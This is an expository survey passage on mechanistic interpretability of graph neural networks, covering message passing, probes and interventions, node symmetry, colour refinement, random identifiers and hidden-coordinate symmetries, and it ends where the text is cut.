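# Reading computation spread across a graph neural network: node symmetry, superposition, aggregation and oversmoothing

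## How a graph neural network computes and what counts as reading it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which consists of a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a citation network, the nodes are documents, and an edge links two documents when one cites the other. Common uses of GNNs include predicting the properties of molecules, classifying documents and recommending products. Researchers also train GNNs to carry out textbook algorithms, such as finding the shortest route between two points. These networks are useful for studying what a GNN has learned, because researchers can compare what the network does with a known correct procedure.

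Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computation inside it, meaning its weights and the intermediate numbers it produces. GNNs pose a particular difficulty because no single place in the network contains the whole algorithm. A GNN applies the same small set of weights at every node and builds up its answer over several rounds in which nodes exchange results with their neighbours.

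### The message-passing layer

Every node $v$ carries a vector of numbers, its node state $h_v$. At the start this holds the node's input features (for an atom, say, its element). A layer then replaces all the states at once. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, splits the work into three steps. Each neighbour $u$ of $v$ supplies a message, computed from the states of both nodes. An aggregation merges the incoming messages into one vector. An update combines that vector with $v$'s previous state. In one line, with edge information added:

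$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = U\Big(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(\ell)},\, h_u^{(\ell)},\, e_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ counts layers, $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ is the data attached to the edge, such as a length or a bond type. $M$ is the message function and $U$ the update function, both usually small neural networks. The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for the aggregation, which can be a sum, mean, maximum, minimum or attention-weighted sum. Its result doesn't depend on the order of the messages. Because $M$ and $U$ have the same weights at every node, one trained GNN can run on graphs of any size.

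*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) introduced the now standard form. It used a sum for the aggregation and showed that at least eight earlier models fit the scheme. After the last layer, a readout turns the final states into an answer. For a question about the whole graph, such as a molecule's energy, the readout pools all the states and must also ignore their order. For a question about each node, it can work from that node's final state alone. After $L$ message-passing layers, a node's state can depend only on nodes up to $L$ edges away.

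Three ways of filling in the equation are common. Below, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*: $h_v' = \sigma\big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} W h_u / \sqrt{d_u d_v}\big)$, where $d_v$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours plus one.
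- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*: $h_v' = \mathrm{MLP}\big((1+\epsilon)\, h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\big)$, where MLP is a small ordinary network (a multilayer perceptron) and $\epsilon$ a fixed or learned number.
- The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*: $h_v' = \sigma\big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \alpha_{vu} W h_u\big)$, where the network computes a score from $W h_v$ and $W h_u$ and rescales the scores around $v$ into positive weights $\alpha_{vu}$ that add up to 1.

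A GCN weights each neighbour using the graph alone, a GAT computes the weights from the current node states, and a GIN weights all neighbours equally and uses an MLP for the rest of the computation. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 200 architectures by such differences, separating the route information takes from its content. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also fit this scheme if every token is treated as a neighbour of every other.

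### Shortest paths on four nodes

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, call the Bellman-Ford algorithm the canonical example of a procedure that matches message passing. It finds the distance from a source node to every other node. Each node holds one number, its best distance so far. In every round, each node adds each neighbour's number to the length of the edge between them, takes the smallest total, and keeps its old value if that is smaller:

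$$x_v \leftarrow \min\big(x_v,\ \min_{u \in N(v)} (x_u + w_{uv})\big)$$

The example graph has four nodes, $s$, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $s$ as the source. Its edges are $s$–$a$ of length 1, $s$–$b$ of length 4, $a$–$b$ of length 2 and $b$–$c$ of length 1. The source starts at 0 and the other nodes start at infinity.

| | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Round 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | ∞ |
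| Round 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Round 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In round 1, only the neighbours of $s$ get finite values, 1 for $a$ and 4 for $b$ over the direct edge. In round 2, $b$ drops to 3 because the route through $a$ has length 1 + 2. In the same round, $c$ gets its first finite value, 5, based on $b$'s round 1 value of 4. In round 3, $c$ falls to 4 because it now uses $b$'s updated value. Round 4 changes nothing. As Nerem and colleagues put it, the values after round $k$ are the best distances achievable with at most $k$ edges. $c$ therefore needs three rounds because its shortest route, $s$–$a$–$b$–$c$, has three edges.

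Each round of the algorithm corresponds exactly to a GNN layer. The message is $x_u + w_{uv}$, the aggregation is a minimum, and the update takes the smaller of the result and the old value. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, used this correspondence to train networks to reproduce the algorithm round by round. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) gives an equivalent version that negates the messages, takes the maximum and negates the result. Infinity has to be replaced by a finite value, and the choice matters to anyone reading the states later. Veličković, Ying and colleagues used the length of the longest shortest path plus one. On this graph that would be 5, which is also the value $c$ holds after round 2 for a real route. Nerem and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using a value above the sum of all edge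 lengths, which here means above 8.

The rule is in the weights, which are the same at every node, and a run of the rule is the whole table, so no single node contains the algorithm. The column for $c$ is ∞, ∞, 5, 4, 4, and countless other graphs would produce the same column. The shortest route is also spread across nodes. If each node also records which neighbour gave it its value, $c$ records $b$, $b$ records $a$, and $a$ records $s$, so recovering the route requires all three records. The networks that Veličković, Ying and colleagues trained had 32 numbers in every node state, so four rounds on four nodes would yield 512 numbers, whereas the algorithm on paper needs 16.

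### Four kinds of reading

Explaining a GNN can mean any of four things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

They may have found which parts of the input mattered for a particular answer. The simplest method is to delete an edge, run the network again and compare the results. In the example, deleting $s$–$a$ raises the distance of $c$ from 4 to 5, while deleting $s$–$b$ leaves it at 4. This explains the one answer correctly but describes the algorithm poorly, because the algorithm includes the direct edge $s$–$b$ in its comparison in every round and would route $c$ over it if $s$–$a$ were longer than 2. The attention weights of a GAT do not by themselves show which parts of the input mattered either, although Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues suggested that analysing them might help interpretability. A weight gives only the share of one neighbour's state in one layer's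 sum, and that state already contains information that earlier layers gathered from other nodes.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that an investigator trains on the states of a frozen network to test what they contain. To probe for distance, the investigator would collect node states after layer 2 from many graphs, pair each with the value that Bellman-Ford gives that node after round 2, and fit a linear regression. If the regression predicts well on new graphs, the distance is decodable from that layer.

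Neither method identifies which connections in the network produce a behaviour. To find them, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) recovers circuits from GNNs trained on shortest paths. It treats every neuron as a point and draws a line wherever the output of one neuron feeds another. Because all nodes share the weights, each neuron has a separate activation at every node of the input graph, a complication that ordinary networks do not have. *MINAR* keeps one copy of each neuron and averages its importance over the nodes. The resulting circuit applies to any graph, but averaging makes it harder to tell where on a given graph each neuron mattered.

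The most demanding kind of reading is to write the learned rule down as a formula. Nerem and colleagues prove that when their network is trained with a penalty on non-zero weights and gets close to the lowest possible loss, each effective round reduces to $\mu \cdot \min_u (h_u + \nu\, w_{uv})$, where $h_u$ is a single number for node $u$, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are constants. When both constants equal 1, this is Bellman-Ford. They also give a toy layer with five parameters in which many different settings implement the same rule, so the formula determines the layer's output but only partly determines its intermediate values. For example, one setting doubles both inputs before the minimum and halves the result after it. At node $b$ in round 2, such a layer would find a minimum of 6 and then output 3.

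### Decodable and used

A probe may decode a property that the network does not use to compute its answer. Suppose each node state holds two numbers, the current distance and the number of edges on the most direct route from the source, and the distance calculation and the readout use only the distance. A probe could decode the edge count perfectly, but setting every edge count to zero would not change any answer.

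Decoding can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the state's design. On graphs where all edges have length 1, distance and edge count are the same number, and a probe for either will find both. And a probe that can compute a lot may do the job itself. Give a large neural network the input states of all the nodes together with the edge lengths, and it could learn to run Bellman-Ford, in which case its success describes the probe. (Failure is no safer a guide: a linear probe misses whatever the states encode in a nonlinear way.)

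To show that the network uses an internal value, which no probe can do, one has to intervene by changing the value, running the rest of the computation, and checking whether the output changes. In the example, if we overwrite $b$'s 3 with a 4 after round 2, $c$ gets 5 instead of 4 in round 3, so $c$ depends on the state of $b$.

Interventions can also mislead, as the same four nodes show. If the run continues for a fourth round, the error disappears, because $b$ recomputes 3 from $a$ in round 3 and $c$ returns to 4 in round 4. An investigator who looked only at the final answer would conclude that the overwritten value had no effect. Overwriting $b$ with 2 instead causes a permanent error, because each node keeps its old value when that is smaller than the new one, so $b$ stays at 2 and $c$ settles at 3. A null result from one intervention is therefore weak evidence that a value goes unused,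 since the result depends on the direction of the change and the round in which one looks.

The standard intervention for circuits is activation patching. He and colleagues describe a form that removes a single connection between neurons and measures how far the output shifts. They also test whether a whole circuit is sufficient, meaning it still performs the task with the rest of the network removed, and whether it is necessary, meaning the network fails without it. They found that a network trained on both distance and reachability derived its reachability answer from the neuron that held the distance, and did not use the separate starting flag it was given for reachability.

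### Fundamental and architectural obstacles

Some difficulties in reading a GNN come from message passing itself, and others come from a particular design. An obstacle is fundamental if it holds for every network in a stated class, whatever the weights. One such class is all networks in which renumbering the input nodes only reorders the output states. An obstacle is architectural if it disappears when one changes the aggregation, the width of the states, the training, or the residual connections (links that add a layer's input to its output). Showing that an obstacle is fundamental requires a proof about the whole class, because failures in trained networks, however many, don't rule out a network in the class that lacks the problem. Finding one such network is enough to refute the claim.

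Xu and colleagues give an example of each kind of obstacle, fundamental and architectural. They prove that no GNN built on neighbourhood aggregation can separate two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test fails to separate. That test gives every node a label, then repeatedly updates it based on the old label and the collection of labels on the node's neighbours. If all nodes start with the same label, the test cannot separate a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two identical neighbours in every round. No choice of weights or aggregation helps, so the obstacle is fundamental for this class. Xu and colleagues also show that taking a mean or a maximum gives the same result for some neighbourhoods that a suitable sum can distinguish. This obstacle is architectural, because changing the aggregation removes it.

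Veličković, Ying and colleagues found that the choice of aggregation affects how well a network works in practice on graphs larger than those it was trained on. They trained on graphs of 20 nodes and measured how often the network predicted the correct preceding node on the shortest path. Accuracy at the last step fell from 93% on 20-node graphs to 44% on 100-node graphs with mean aggregation, but only from 97% to 89% with maximum aggregation.

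Any such limit must also specify whether it applies to a node's update or to an interpreter, because the two have different information. A node's update uses only that node's state and its incoming messages, while an interpreter has every state at every layer, all the weights, and the input graph. After round 2, the number 5 at $c$ is not enough to determine which route produced it, but an interpreter can look at the row for round 1, find a 4 at $b$, and trace it back to the direct edge from $s$. In the example of the ring and the triangles, an interpreter can easily tell the two graphs apart by looking at them, but will find no trace of the difference in the node states.

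## Node order: why no node keeps a fixed position

Before a computer can process a graph, someone has to number its nodes. A file could list the four nodes of the shortest-path example as $s$, $a$, $b$, $c$ or in any of 23 other orders, and the graph would be the same. GNNs treat all these numberings alike. This is sensible, but many methods for reading other networks depend on fixed positions, which the nodes of a GNN don't have.

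### Permutation equivariance

Two matrices describe the input. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of input features per node. A permutation matrix $P$ renumbers the nodes: $PX$ puts the feature rows in the new order, and $PAP^\top$ reorders both the rows and the columns of $A$. A network $f$ that returns one state per node is permutation equivariant if, for every graph and every $P$,

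$$f(PAP^\top, PX) = P f(A, X)$$

Reordering the nodes reorders their states in the same way but does not change them. For a single output describing the whole graph, the corresponding property is permutation invariance, $g(PAP^\top, PX) = g(A, X)$. *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber, 2026) requires any function on graphs to be permutation equivariant or invariant, because otherwise its output would depend on an arbitrary node ordering.

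A message-passing layer is equivariant to node renumbering by construction. Renumbering can change the order in which a node's neighbours are listed, but the node keeps the same neighbours. The aggregation ignores their order, and every node in a layer uses the same message and update functions. A stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant.

### Automorphic nodes have identical states

Some renumberings leave a graph exactly as it was. Such a renumbering is an automorphism, and it satisfies both $PAP^\top = A$ and $PX = X$. Let $H = f(A, X)$ be the matrix of node states. Then

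$$PH = P f(A, X) = f(PAP^\top, PX) = f(A, X) = H$$

The second step uses equivariance, and the third uses the two conditions on $P$. If $P$ moves node $u$ to the place of node $v$, then row $v$ of $PH$ is row $u$ of $H$. Since $PH = H$, it follows that $h_u = h_v$.

In a path of three nodes, 1–2–3, with the same feature at every node, swapping nodes 1 and 3 changes nothing because both connect only to node 2. The two ends must therefore have the same state after every layer. For example, if each layer adds the neighbours' numbers to a node's own, the states go from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 3, 2) and then (5, 7, 5), so only node 2 becomes different from the others.

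The proof does not rely on message passing, so adding layers, widening the states or changing the aggregation cannot help. *GNNs Meet Sequence Models Along the Shortest-Path* (2025) notes that the same holds for networks that compute with groups of nodes instead of single nodes. This is a fundamental obstacle, in the sense of the previous section, for all equivariant networks.

Such symmetry is also common in real data. The carbon skeleton of propane is this three-node path. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) reports that over half of the molecules in the standard ZINC250k collection have more than one symmetry, and 18% have four or more. These counts include the trivial symmetry that moves no atom, so over half of the molecules contain at least one pair of atoms that an equivariant network cannot tell apart.

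No probe can separate such a pair, because it would get the same input for both nodes. But overwriting the state of node 1 alone breaks the symmetry, so the two ends can differ from then on. Because the network is equivariant, the same intervention at node 3 has the mirror-image effect, so one experiment covers both ends.

### Colour refinement

Nodes can also have identical states without being automorphic. The tool for finding them is colour refinement, the relabelling procedure of the Weisfeiler-Leman test. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) gives it in full:

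1. Colour every node by its input features. Without features, all nodes start with the same colour.
2. Give each node a new colour based on its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours, which records how often each colour occurs but not in what order. Two nodes receive the same new colour only if both parts match.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round no longer splits any group of same-coloured nodes.
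4. To compare two graphs, run the procedure on both and count the nodes of each colour. If the counts differ, the graphs differ. If the counts agree, the question stays open.

On a path of five nodes without features, it runs like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | p | p | p | p | p |
| Round 1 | q | r | r | r | q |
| Round 2 | t | u | v | u | t |

In round 1 the ends split off because they have only one neighbour. In round 2 the middle node splits from nodes 2 and 4 because each of those has an end as a neighbour. A third round would rename the colours but leave the groups unchanged. Here the final groups are exactly the sets of automorphic nodes.

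A message-passing layer uses the same information as step 2, so two nodes with the same colour after $k$ rounds have the same state after $k$ layers, whatever the weights. Xu and colleagues describe a colour as representing a tree of height $k$, with the node at its root, its neighbours on the first level, their neighbours on the second, and so on. A probe of a node's state can therefore find at most the information in this tree. Xu and colleagues also prove that a network reaches the full power of the test if its aggregation, updates and readout never map different inputs to the same output.

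The tree also shows why the test fails to separate the ring of six nodes from the two triangles. From any node in either graph, the tree branches in two at every level, so all the trees are identical. A walk of three steps can return to its starting node on a triangle but not on the ring. The test misses this difference because the tree doesn't record when two of its entries are the same node.

The limit on rings and triangles applies to fewer networks than the result on automorphic nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes stronger versions of the test that colour groups of $k$ nodes at a time. Their power grows strictly with $k$, and there are networks that match each level, but the computation required grows as $n^k$ for a graph of $n$ nodes, which confines them to small graphs. So message-passing networks cannot avoid the failure on the ring, but some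 other equivariant networks can. The failure is also rarer in practice than the theory might suggest. According to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023), the basic test can distinguish most graphs in common benchmark datasets.

### Comparing nodes by role

In an image network, position 12 is the same corner of every picture. The same is true of networks on a fixed mesh, and tokens in a text at least have an order. In a GNN, "neuron 7 at node 12" has no counterpart in another graph. (The 7 is arbitrary too, because hidden units can trade places between training runs, but it does stay fixed within one trained network.)

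Suppose an investigator records neuron 7 on a thousand molecules and averages its value at node 12. This average doesn't show how the neuron responds to a particular kind of atom. If the numbering is random, it estimates the neuron's typical value over all atoms, as the average at node 3 would. If the numbering follows a convention, for instance because the software that wrote the files starts at one end of each molecule, the average will reflect that convention.

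The alternative is to compare nodes by their structural role. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) does this for small trained networks, most of them three-layer GINs. For each neuron, it records the activation at every node of every graph and applies a threshold to find the nodes where the neuron is active. It then searches for a logical description that picks out nearly the same set of nodes. The descriptions combine simple properties such as "is carbon", "is next to oxygen" or "has at most seven neighbours".

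Many neurons had good matches. In a network trained to recognise molecules that cause mutations, one neuron was active on carbon rings and another on NO₂ groups, which chemists associate with such molecules. In a network that classified films by genre from graphs of actors who had worked together, one neuron was active at nodes with at most seven neighbours and contributed to the prediction "action", while another was active at nodes with at most five and contributed to "romance".

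These descriptions are correlations, and Xuanyuan and colleagues found that several neurons with clear descriptions contributed little to the prediction. Colour refinement also shows that a three-layer GIN cannot determine whether an atom lies on a ring. An atom deep inside a long unbranched carbon chain has the same tree of height three as an atom in an unbranched carbon ring, so the "carbon ring" neuron must give both the same value. The description fits the molecules in the dataset, presumably because the neuron relies on local patterns that usually occur in rings, but it could fail on others.

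Nodes that share a colour after three rounds have identical states in every three-layer network, so averaging over them adds nothing. But in graphs with rich features, almost every node may have its own colour. Useful roles lie between these extremes in breadth, and the task usually suggests them. For shortest paths, an investigator might group nodes by their current distance from the source, or by whether that distance fell in the last round.

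Symmetry also makes part of the work easier. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), which covers networks built around symmetries, describes a GNN layer as one local function applied at every node. An investigator who works out that function at node $b$ has also worked it out for $a$, $c$ and every node of every other graph. An ordinary network that takes the whole adjacency matrix as a flat list of numbers could handle each of the 24 numberings of a four-node graph differently, and a reader would have to check them all.

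### Random features and node identifiers

The most direct way to break the symmetry is to give the nodes different inputs. In *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (2020), Abboud and colleagues attached random numbers to the nodes and proved that message passing can then approximate any function of graphs of a fixed size, to within any chosen error and with probability as close to 1 as desired. The random numbers make it possible, for example, to distinguish the ring from the triangles. If every node sends its neighbours its own number and then the numbers it received, a node on a triangle receives each neighbour's number from the other neighbour too, which never happens on the ring.

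Gonon and colleagues extended the result to directed graphs with features on both nodes and edges, and to fixed identifiers as well as random ones. The output depends on the draw and is invariant only on average. They propose running the network on several draws and averaging the outputs, and they prove that this preserves universality.

Universality on graphs of one size does not carry over to a single network for all sizes. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (Nerem, Black and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which changing every random input by at most $\delta$ changes the output by at most $L\delta$, with the same $L$ for graphs of any size. Networks that use a mean or a maximum throughout meet this condition. In these networks, rounding every random input to the nearest of a finite set of values, or colours, shifts the expected output by at most $L$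 times the largest rounding error. The number of colours depends on the target function and the accuracy, but not on graph size.

The number of draws needed to tell two graphs apart can therefore grow exponentially with graph size. The proof joins many copies of the ring and the triangle pair into two large graphs, so that failing to separate any one copy hides the difference between the large graphs. With two colours, all six nodes of a ring get the same colour in one draw out of 32, and the ring and its triangle pair are both single-coloured in one draw out of 1,024. In a large enough graph, this almost certainly happens somewhere.

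A few random colours can be enough for ordinary tasks. Nerem, Black and colleagues took a network trained with one random number per node on a benchmark of logical formulas written as graphs. When they rounded each number to one of two values, accuracy went from 98.68% to 98.62%, so anyone tracing such a network could work with two labels instead of a continuum. They also trained networks to find certain bridges, edges whose removal disconnects part of a graph, on graphs of 16 or 32 nodes and tested them on graphs of 512. Without random colours, the network gave every edge the same score and had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. Accuracy rose as they added colours. The 50% is partly due to the aggregation, because the network took maximums, which cannot count neighbours when all inputs are equal.

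Ideally, the identifiers help with the computation, but their particular values don't affect the answer. In *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) study what networks can compute under this condition. They show that networks with sum aggregation and continuous update functions still cannot test whether a node lies on a triangle.

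The ring can be wrapped twice around a triangle, so that opposite nodes of the ring land on the same corner. If each ring node gets the identifier of its corner, the states on the ring match those on the triangle exactly, and a network that outputs a positive number ("yes") on the triangle also does so on the ring. Two ring nodes now share each identifier, but identifiers must be unique. Changing them very slightly makes them all different, and a continuous network's output also changes only slightly and stays positive. Since the answer must not depend on the identifiers, the network outputs "yes" on the ring for every choice of them, when the correct answer is "no".

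The restriction disappears if the update functions can be discontinuous, or if identifiers always differ by some minimum amount, as they do in fixed-precision arithmetic. Soeteman and colleagues show that sum networks can then compute any property that depends only on a node's surroundings up to a fixed distance. *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-layer network that detects triangles whatever the identifiers are. This is possible because the network checks whether two identifiers are exactly equal, and that check is discontinuous.

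Trained networks often depend on the values of random node identifiers, even when new values are drawn throughout training. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained several kinds of GNN this way, giving each node 64 random numbers as its identifier. They then drew identifiers 10,000 times per example and measured how often the network gave its most common answer. A score of 1 means the identifiers never changed the answer. In most cases the score fell as training went on, and on some two-class tasks it came close to 0.5, the lowest possible value.

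A theorem in the same work matters more for interpretability. It states that if every layer's states are independent of the identifier values, the network can compute only what it could without identifiers. Identifiers can therefore add power only if the states of at least one hidden layer change with the identifier values, even if the final answer stays the same. A probe that works with one random assignment of identifiers may fail with another, so an investigator has to test it on many. Testing many assignments can show that a network depends on its identifiers, but there is no general way to prove that it doesn't. Soeteman and colleagues show that for one class of networks with maximum aggregation, no algorithm can decide whether a network depends on its identifiers.

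### Positions from eigenvectors

Another approach takes identifiers from the graph itself. It uses the Laplacian, a matrix built from the adjacency matrix and each node's number of neighbours. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns one number to every node. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly along the edges, so nearby nodes tend to get similar numbers. A network can use the first few eigenvectors as a kind of coordinate system.

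This is enough to separate the ring from the triangles. The eigenvalues of the ring are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4. Those of the two triangles are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each separate piece.

On the three-node path, one eigenvector is $(1, 0, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives the two automorphic ends different numbers. The theorem still holds because the negative of this eigenvector is equally valid, and which end is positive depends on the software. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) calls this sign ambiguity and also describes basis ambiguity, which arises when an eigenvalue occurs more than once. Any rotation of the eigenvectors that share the eigenvalue is then equally valid. On the ring, the two eigenvectors for eigenvalue 1 place the six nodes around a circle, and the starting angle is arbitrary. In both cases, the same graph can produce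 different node states and different outputs.

The signs of $k$ eigenvectors can be chosen in $2^k$ ways. Early users flipped signs at random during training and hoped that the network would learn to ignore them. Lim and colleagues (2022) considered this too much to learn in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, and their SignNet removes the ambiguity by design. *On the Expressive Power of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (2024) summarises SignNet as replacing each eigenvector $v$ with $\phi(v) + \phi(-v)$, where $\phi$ is a learned equivariant function, so that flipping the sign only swaps the two terms. SignNet also makes the two ends of the path identical again, because the whole procedure is now equivariant.

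Removing the ambiguity can also remove useful information. *Spectral Graph Neural Networks are Incomplete on Graphs with a Simple Spectrum* (Hordan, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2025) gives two different sets of eigenvectors on twelve nodes that a broad family of sign-invariant networks cannot tell apart, even though no eigenvalue repeats and neither set has any symmetry. The example depends on the eigenvectors having many zeros. When there are fewer zeros than nodes, the same networks can distinguish all such cases. Encodings based on random walks avoid the sign problem, but their expressive power is limited (*Laplacian Canonization*, 2023).

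### Automorphism in link prediction

Identical node states cause the most direct trouble in predicting missing edges. A typical method computes a state for each node, then scores each pair of nodes from their two states. In a ring of six identical nodes, the nodes are interchangeable, so all six states are equal. Two nodes that are two steps apart therefore receive the same score as two on opposite sides, even though the two pairs are not interchangeable. Chamberlain and colleagues call this the automorphic node problem in *Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction with Subgraph Sketching* (2022).

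Shao, Käfer and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs*, try to measure how much edge symmetry matters. They run colour refinement and calculate the share of edges whose pair of end colours also appears on another edge. They then apply a power transformation to spread the values between 0 and 1. The ratio is 0.001 for a protein network, 0.139 for the citation network Cora and 0.505 for a scientific collaboration network. On synthetic graphs, where they could vary the ratio, standard GNNs did well at low values and much worse at high ones. At 0.88, all the GNNs they tested scored below LINKX, a model without message passing, by up to 15%.

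The proposed remedy, EO-GNN, deliberately breaks symmetries by dropping edges and node features at random, more often where many nodes share a colour, and by adding random noise to a learned vector for each colour. It had the best score on all seven real datasets, but its lead doesn't follow the ratio closely. It beat the next best method by 19.49 points on Pubmed, where the ratio is 0.216, and by 4.34 on the collaboration network, where the ratio is 0.505. The metrics differ between datasets, and EO-GNN also uses the common neighbours of a pair, so breaking symmetry may not explain the whole improvement. The ratio is a rough guide, because two true edges with matching colours can both correctly get a high score. Errors arise when a true edge has the same colours as a pair that should have no edge.

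Shao and colleagues also state that their theory assumes identical features at every node. In Cora, each node is a document with its own words, so two documents in matching positions in the graph would usually have different states from the first layer on.

### What the features decide

Equivariance holds for every message-passing network and every input, so node numbers have no meaning across graphs, however rich the features are, unless the features include a meaningful identifier. The theorem that automorphic nodes have equal states requires $PX = X$, so the features determine which nodes it applies to. If we remove the edge lengths and the source flag from the four-node shortest-path graph, $s$ and $a$ become automorphic, since each connects to the other and to $b$. Restoring only the flag on $s$ separates them, and then no two nodes of that graph are interchangeable.

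But features help to tell nodes apart only where the features differ. Every carbon in the six-membered ring of cyclohexane and the three-membered ring of cyclopropane is bonded to two hydrogens and two other carbons. A message-passing network that receives only the atoms and their bonds therefore gives all of these carbons the same state at every layer.

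## Hidden coordinates: why messages appear rotated

Renumbering the nodes of a graph multiplies the matrix of node states $H$ on the left, which reorders the states without changing the numbers inside them. A GNN also has a symmetry under changes of hidden coordinates, which multiply $H$ on the right. These changes keep each state at its node but alter the numbers inside it. The hidden coordinates come from the random starting weights and training, so two networks can compute the same function and still hold different numbers at every node.

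### A change that cancels out

Suppose a layer sums the messages $m_u$ arriving at a node and multiplies the result by a matrix $W$. Take any invertible matrix $R$, replace every message by $R m_u$, and replace $W$ by $WR^{-1}$. Then

$$WR^{-1} \sum_u R\, m_u = WR^{-1}R \sum_u m_u = W \sum_u m_u$$

The first step works because multiplying every message by $R$ and then summing gives the same result as summing first and then multiplying by $R$. If the network's message function ends in a matrix multiplication, $R$ merges with that matrix, so the network needs no extra part to produce the new messages. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the same derivation for two consecutive linear layers and find similar freedoms in attention.

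For example, let two messages be the forces $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, which add up to $(4, 2)$. The matrix $R$ with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ turns them into $(3, 3)$ and $(3, -1)$, which add up to $(6, 2)$, and $R^{-1}$ turns that back into $(4, 2)$. The first coordinate used to be the force along the x-axis. Now it is the x and y parts added together. ("Rotated" is a loose word for this, because $R$ can also stretch and shear.)

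This is a problem for anyone who reads coordinates one at a time, for instance by labelling individual neurons. A linear probe still works because its weights can be adjusted to undo $R$. The product $W m_u$, one message's contribution to the next layer, is the same for every $R$, so an interpreter who has the weights can read the messages from that product.

### What a nonlinearity fixes

The cancellation fails if a nonlinear function sits between $R$ and $R^{-1}$. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it sends both $(1, -1)$ and $(1, -2)$ to $(1, 0)$. If the two inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, ReLU gives about $(1.41, 0)$ and $(2.12, 0)$. No matrix can turn $(1, 0)$ into two different vectors, so no later layer can undo the rotation.

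Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which invertible matrices $A$ pass through a function $\sigma$ that acts on each coordinate separately, meaning that some matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Ax) = B\sigma(x)$ for all $x$. With no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only reorderings of the units combined with positive rescalings do, and with a sigmoid, only reorderings do.

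Experiments on image classifiers also tested this. In one, researchers transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. In another, they counted how many units matched a human concept. Rotating the coordinates lowered the count in a standard network, but not in networks with no activation function at the point examined. Individual neurons are thus a sensible unit of study only where an activation function acts on them.

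In a GCN with ReLU, the nonlinearity acts directly on the summed messages, which fixes their coordinates up to reordering and rescaling. Taking a maximum instead of a sum fixes them to the same extent. But many GNNs compute messages with one MLP and feed their sum into another. Only a sum lies between the last matrix of the first MLP and the first matrix of the second, so those two matrices can absorb any invertible linear change of the messages' coordinates without changing the network's output.

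Even with a nonlinearity, a network with more neurons than it needs can compute the same function using different internal representations. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer, where one can add neurons whose effects cancel, duplicate neurons or rescale them without changing any output. These changes alter which inputs have similar internal representations, and the range of possible similarity patterns grows with width until it reaches a limit. Under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares leaves only one pattern, so a penalty on squared weights during training can determine the pattern even though the network's function does not.

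### Forces as messages

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, studied message coordinates in simulations where the true forces were known. They simulated four or eight particles in two or three dimensions under six laws: forces falling off as $1/r$ and $1/r^2$, electric charges, springs, damped springs, and a force that vanishes below a certain distance. Each particle was a node connected to all the others, with its position, velocity, mass and charge as features. One MLP computed a message for each pair, the network summed the messages, and a second MLP predicted the particle's acceleration. The training data contained accelerations but no forces.

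They trained this network in four ways:

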